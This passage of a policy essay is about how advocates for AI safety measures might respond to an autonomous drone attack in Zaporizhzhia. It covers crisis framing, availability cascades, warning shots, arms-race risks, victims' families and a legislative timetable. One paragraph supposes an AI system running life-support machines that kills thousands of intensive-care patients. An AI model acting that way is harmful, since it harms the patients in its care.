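On this argument, an alarming misuse of AI might similarly empower people who worry mainly about humans losing control of AI systems. They would need to have a policy ready and officials who saw the attack as a sign of larger dangers, but they wouldn't have to show that the policy would have stopped the attack. The public wouldn't have to demand the policy first, since Bush's officials led the campaign for war.

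Supporters of the Iraq War used September 11 to advance their cause, but AI advocates would be in a weaker position after a drone attack. September 11 killed almost 3,000 people in the United States, and a drone attack that kills three or four would create far less fear. Supporters of the war also already held senior positions, including vice president and defence secretary, while most advocates of AI safety measures are trying to persuade officials from outside government. The people best placed to use a drone attack to advance their cause may be those who want more military AI.

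The war also gained support from the false belief that Saddam had been personally involved in the September 11 attacks, which 69 percent of Americans thought at least somewhat likely in an August 2003 *Washington Post* poll. Investigators later found that Iraq had no stockpiles of the weapons Bush had given as the main reason for the invasion. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and over 4,000 American troops died in the war and the violence that followed.

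Supporting the Iraq war hurt some politicians only years later. Bush won re-election in 2004 against John Kerry, who had also backed the war by voting to authorise it. But in 2008, Hillary Clinton's vote for the war helped Barack Obama defeat her for the Democratic nomination. An advocate who overstates the evidence after a drone attack might likewise win the first argument but lose credibility years later, perhaps just when a more serious AI incident makes it essential.

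### Contests over blame

Opponents can also attack a stretched argument immediately. *Crisis exploitation*, by Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, describes how officials and their critics compete after a crisis to explain what happened, who was responsible and what should change. Crisis exploitation is the deliberate use of such an explanation to raise or lower support for people in office or for a policy. Both sides do this, for example when a minister calls an attack unforeseeable or a campaigner calls it proof of negligence.

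Boin and colleagues distinguish three ways to frame a crisis: as an unfortunate incident with no wider meaning, as a threat to arrangements that deserve protection, or as an opportunity to expose the flaws in those arrangements. After the concert attack, the drone's manufacturer would probably prefer the first frame and the police the second. Critics of the police or of AI companies would choose the third.

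This makes a poor fit risky, apart from any question of honesty. If campaigners blame a frontier developer whose model had no role in the attack, the developer can refute them with that one fact, and the public may remember that it was innocent. The campaigners might also draw attention away from those who were responsible, such as a city that turned down counter-drone training.

### Availability cascades

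An alarming story can also become more convincing simply because people keep repeating it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) calls this an availability cascade. People hear a belief more often, find it more plausible, and then repeat it themselves. The cascade builds on the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event to be more likely if examples come easily to mind.

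Some people join a cascade because they know little about the subject and reasonably assume that others know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet, or even express agreement, to avoid seeming callous or foolish. Activists, companies or officials who try to start a cascade are called "availability entrepreneurs". They resemble policy entrepreneurs, but they try to influence what the public believes about a risk and don't need a policy proposal.

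Kuran and Sunstein's main example of a harmful cascade is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to an old chemical dump. Residents' fears became national news in 1978, and in 1980 Congress created Superfund, an expensive programme for cleaning up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein say that scientists found the claims of health hazards essentially unfounded, but that the fear and the policy lasted anyway. Someone who doubts an accepted danger has little to gain by saying so alone, and younger people learn about the danger from a debate that the original scare still shapes.

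Love Canal is a less clear example than they suggest. Later research found that babies born there before the evacuation were more likely than expected to be premature. So experts can also dismiss a danger too soon, and a government that waits for them to agree may leave people exposed.

Kuran and Sunstein also acknowledge that cascades can do good by overcoming apathy about a neglected problem. A person who raises the problem alone may look like a fanatic, but a campaign can make it safe for others to admit they are worried too. Advocates who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe can reasonably say this describes their situation. Whether a cascade about AI would be harmful depends largely on whether they are right about the danger, and a drone attack provides little evidence of that.

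Their worry about bad law is harder to dismiss. They argue that the United States sets its priorities badly, citing estimates that some safety rules cost $100,000 per life saved while rules on certain carcinogens cost more than $10 million. Critics have disputed such figures, but a legislature frightened of drones could easily spend heavily on registering hobbyists and neglect a larger danger that nobody has filmed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins have a similar concern about AI, which they call "governance by streetlight", where officials regulate the risks they happen to learn about and developers escape regulation for the ones they conceal.

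Kuran and Sunstein proposed protecting civil servants from sudden public pressure through outside review of the science, comparisons of costs and benefits, and a public website with reliable information about risks. Advocates can do some of this themselves by asking sceptical experts to criticise a proposal before any attack happens.

An advocate can still use an attack to get a meeting about a broader proposal. To do this honestly, the advocate should say at the start that the attack did not involve a frontier model, and then give the separate evidence for the broader danger. This is less dramatic than calling the attack a preview of a catastrophe, but an investigation of the attack will not undermine the argument.

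### Preparing without hoping for harm

Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, objects to relying on warning shots. She finds it callous to hope for a disaster that advocates are supposed to be trying to prevent. She also thinks it is mistaken, because most people won't understand what an AI disaster means unless someone has prepared them for it.

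Her example is an AI system that controls life-support machines and kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update. Some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. The AI industry may dispute the finding, and even people who accept the finding may disagree about what to do.

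Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know it would signal danger, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. For her, the release of ChatGPT was such an event. She had studied why many linguists thought computers would struggle with human language, so she understood at once how much had changed, and she left her job in another field to campaign. She concludes that advocates should spend their time persuading people now, which they would have to do anyway if no warning ever came.

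Zaporizhzhia supports much of this. The world took seven weeks to learn that the drone was autonomous, and people then disagreed about whether the problem was Russia, Nvidia or autonomous weapons. But her conditions are too strict for narrow measures. Few Americans had thought about poisoned medicine before the Tylenol murders, but people didn't need a theory of product tampering to see why a bottle should have a seal. The preparation she recommends matters most for proposals like a pause, whose connection to any one attack is hard to see.

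Critics have replied that people can prepare for a "window of opportunity" without wanting anyone to get hurt. They suggest writing proposals in advance, getting to know officials, and avoiding exaggerated claims that would make advocates less credible when the window opens. Elmore agreed with these suggestions and saw no conflict with her argument, but she maintained that they depend on a movement that has already done the slow work of persuading people.

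Another critic thought small accidents are mainly useful because engineers can study them, as investigators study air crashes. This is a good argument for investigating AI incidents in detail and publishing the findings. It applies less well to deliberate attacks, because an attacker who reads the report can adapt.

A scheduled event can open a policy window without a disaster. *How the World Cup became a ‘forcing function’ for drone security* (Teale, 2026) describes how the tournament made American states and cities think much harder about managing their skies, though some people found the process a little "chaotic". The Los Angeles Olympics in July 2028 will give them another deadline.

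Preparing for a crisis can still turn into hoping for one. Someone whose funding or reputation depends on a crisis has a reason to exaggerate small incidents. In New Hampshire, Steve Kramer went further and arranged the fake Biden call himself, which he said was meant as a warning. An organisation can reduce this temptation by also working on measures that would make an attack less likely, even if success would leave it with less to campaign about.

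### The people who died

Campaigners often use victims' names and photographs because these hold attention better than statistics. Families may welcome this. Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani chose to campaign against sexual deepfakes and could speak for themselves about what they wanted from Congress. Tetiana Bubynets, who was studying accounting in Zaporizhzhia, could not choose whether to be part of a campaign or say what she wanted from it.

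Advocates should therefore ask the family before putting a victim's picture in a campaign, and accept a refusal. They should also tell relatives which measure they propose and whether it would have saved the victim. It would be hard to justify using Bubynets's death to promote chatbot audits without telling her family that no chatbot is known to have been involved.

Ukrainians may also disagree with foreign campaigners about the remedy. Some bereaved families may want a ban on autonomous weapons, while others may want better air defences or more autonomous weapons for Ukraine's own army. Advocates can still argue for a ban, but they shouldn't imply that the victims would have agreed.

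### A faster arms race

Alarm about a technology can speed up its development. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans were frightened of Soviet rockets. Within four months, the United States created the agency now called DARPA. It also built more rockets of its own and greatly increased its spending on science.

The Zaporizhzhia drone could easily have the same effect, because it shows commanders a way around jamming. An army that expects to face such weapons will want its own. It may also want AI to control its interceptors, because human operators can't react fast enough to a large group of drones. Tom's Hardware quotes Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, as saying that "machines are making decisions to strike". Both treaty campaigners and arms companies could use that quote to support their case.

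Advocates can lower this risk by describing the attack accurately. The drone missed its target, so calling it a precise and unstoppable killer is wrong and gives its makers good publicity. Advocates can also support physical defences for cities and hospitals without endorsing autonomous attacks. This won't stop armies that have already decided to buy such weapons, but it avoids giving them another argument.

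A drone attack could also shift decisions about civilian AI towards the military. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that security agencies may take over if civilian agencies lack the staff and procedures to handle a new danger. Security agencies know a lot about weapons, but they tend to prefer secrecy and central control. They might evaluate models in secret, which would make it hard for companies and independent researchers to challenge the results.

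### A timetable

Of the 27 measures in the earlier comparison, governments adopted ten within 100 days and four more within a year. The table gives rough periods based on those cases, counted from when the public learns what happened.

| Period | What governments decide | What advocates need | What opponents can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before an attack | Very little | A short draft, a cost estimate, a legal basis and sponsors from more than one party | Promise voluntary action or ask for another study |
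| First week | What kind of problem it is, and any emergency orders | Reliable facts and one specific request | Call for patience or promote another explanation |
| First three months | Most agency rules and the fastest laws | Text that is ready for a vote, and witnesses for hearings | Propose a weaker measure or use procedure to delay |
| Rest of the first year | Slower laws and budgets | A larger bill to carry the measure, and a deadline | Remove it from that bill, add exemptions or shorten its life |
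| After the first year | Implementing rules, renewals and court cases | Staff who still work on the issue | Sue, press for delay or let the measure expire |

**Before an attack**, advocates should work as hard on a measure's legal basis as on its text. They should know which agency could act alone, under which law, and whether that law would survive a court challenge like the one that ended the ban on bump stocks. They also need a version for each likely kind of attack, because a proposal about radio-controlled drones would look out of date after an attack by an autonomous one. For some attacks, it may be best to propose nothing. A group that works only on frontier models could decide in advance to make no proposal after an ordinary drone attack and to offer its experts to answer reporters' questions.

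**In the first week**, officials may act before anyone knows the facts. New Zealand restricted sales of semi-automatic guns on the sixth day, and Biden signed his cybersecurity order on the fifth day after the pipeline attack. Advocates should say what is unknown, including whether AI was involved at all, because early accounts can be wrong. The police in Matsumoto suspected the wrong man for months. Opponents will often say that it is too early to discuss policy, and the best reply is a specific proposal that was public before the attack.

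**In the first three months**, an opponent's most effective move may be to propose an easier alternative. After the Las Vegas shooting, the National Rifle Association's suggestion that ATF review bump stocks reduced the pressure on Congress to act. Advocates should decide in advance which compromises they would accept. For example, a voluntary promise by AI companies to monitor misuse might be worth accepting if the companies also agree to publish how often they alert the police.

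**During the rest of the year**, the measure needs to go into a bill that legislators have to pass anyway. This can take more than one attempt. Rand Paul blocked Gary Peters's drone bill in December 2024, but Peters kept working on it. A year later, three days before the measure became law as part of the defence bill, the congressional record of the *SAFER SKIES Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) listed two Republicans and another Democrat as his co-sponsors. Advocates of AI legislation should expect a similar wait. Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought in July that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI law in 2026, and that the administration would have to act first.

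### Provisions that outlast attention

Much of what happens after the first year depends on details that hardly anyone notices when the law passes. Three kinds of provision are worth fighting for while people are still paying attention.

The first is **funding** for permanent staff. Legislators like to buy equipment after an attack because doing so is quick and visible, but a counter-drone system is useless without trained people to operate it. The bioterrorism grants of 2002 show how annual budgets can gradually weaken a programme. Several years of guaranteed money would protect training places better than a larger sum for one year. Opponents of a law may find it easier to cut its budget than to repeal it, since a cut attracts less notice.

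**Reporting duties** can also last, because companies build them into their routines and the reports give officials a reason to stay interested. But the duty should begin even if the agency is late with its detailed rule. In 1984, after years of delay over hazardous waste rules, Congress banned the disposal of certain wastes on land from fixed dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. This clause, which lawyers call a hammer, gave companies a reason to want the rule finished, whereas delay suits most companies under the fertiliser law. A law on AI misuse could similarly require developers to report serious cases from a fixed date, in whatever form they choose until the agency prescribes one.

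**Review dates** are usually safer than sunset clauses for a measure with few organised supporters. After a review, the rule stays in force unless someone changes it, so a single objection can't end it as one ended the chemical-plant programme. A review also addresses Kuran and Sunstein's worry that a mistaken law will remain in place despite the evidence against it. The law should set a deadline for the government's reply, to avoid a delay like the one over Australia's law on violent videos.

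A sunset clause makes more sense for powers that officials could abuse, such as intercepting radio signals near a crowd. The agencies that use those powers will usually lobby to renew them, so the powers are less likely to expire by accident.

Opponents can use a review too, as New Zealand's shooting clubs did when parliament revised their rules in 2025. Supporters will need evidence that the rule works by the time it is reviewed, so the law should require officials to collect it from the start. For counter-drone powers, officials could record how often police disabled a drone, how many of those drones were dangerous, and how often the equipment interfered with people's phones.
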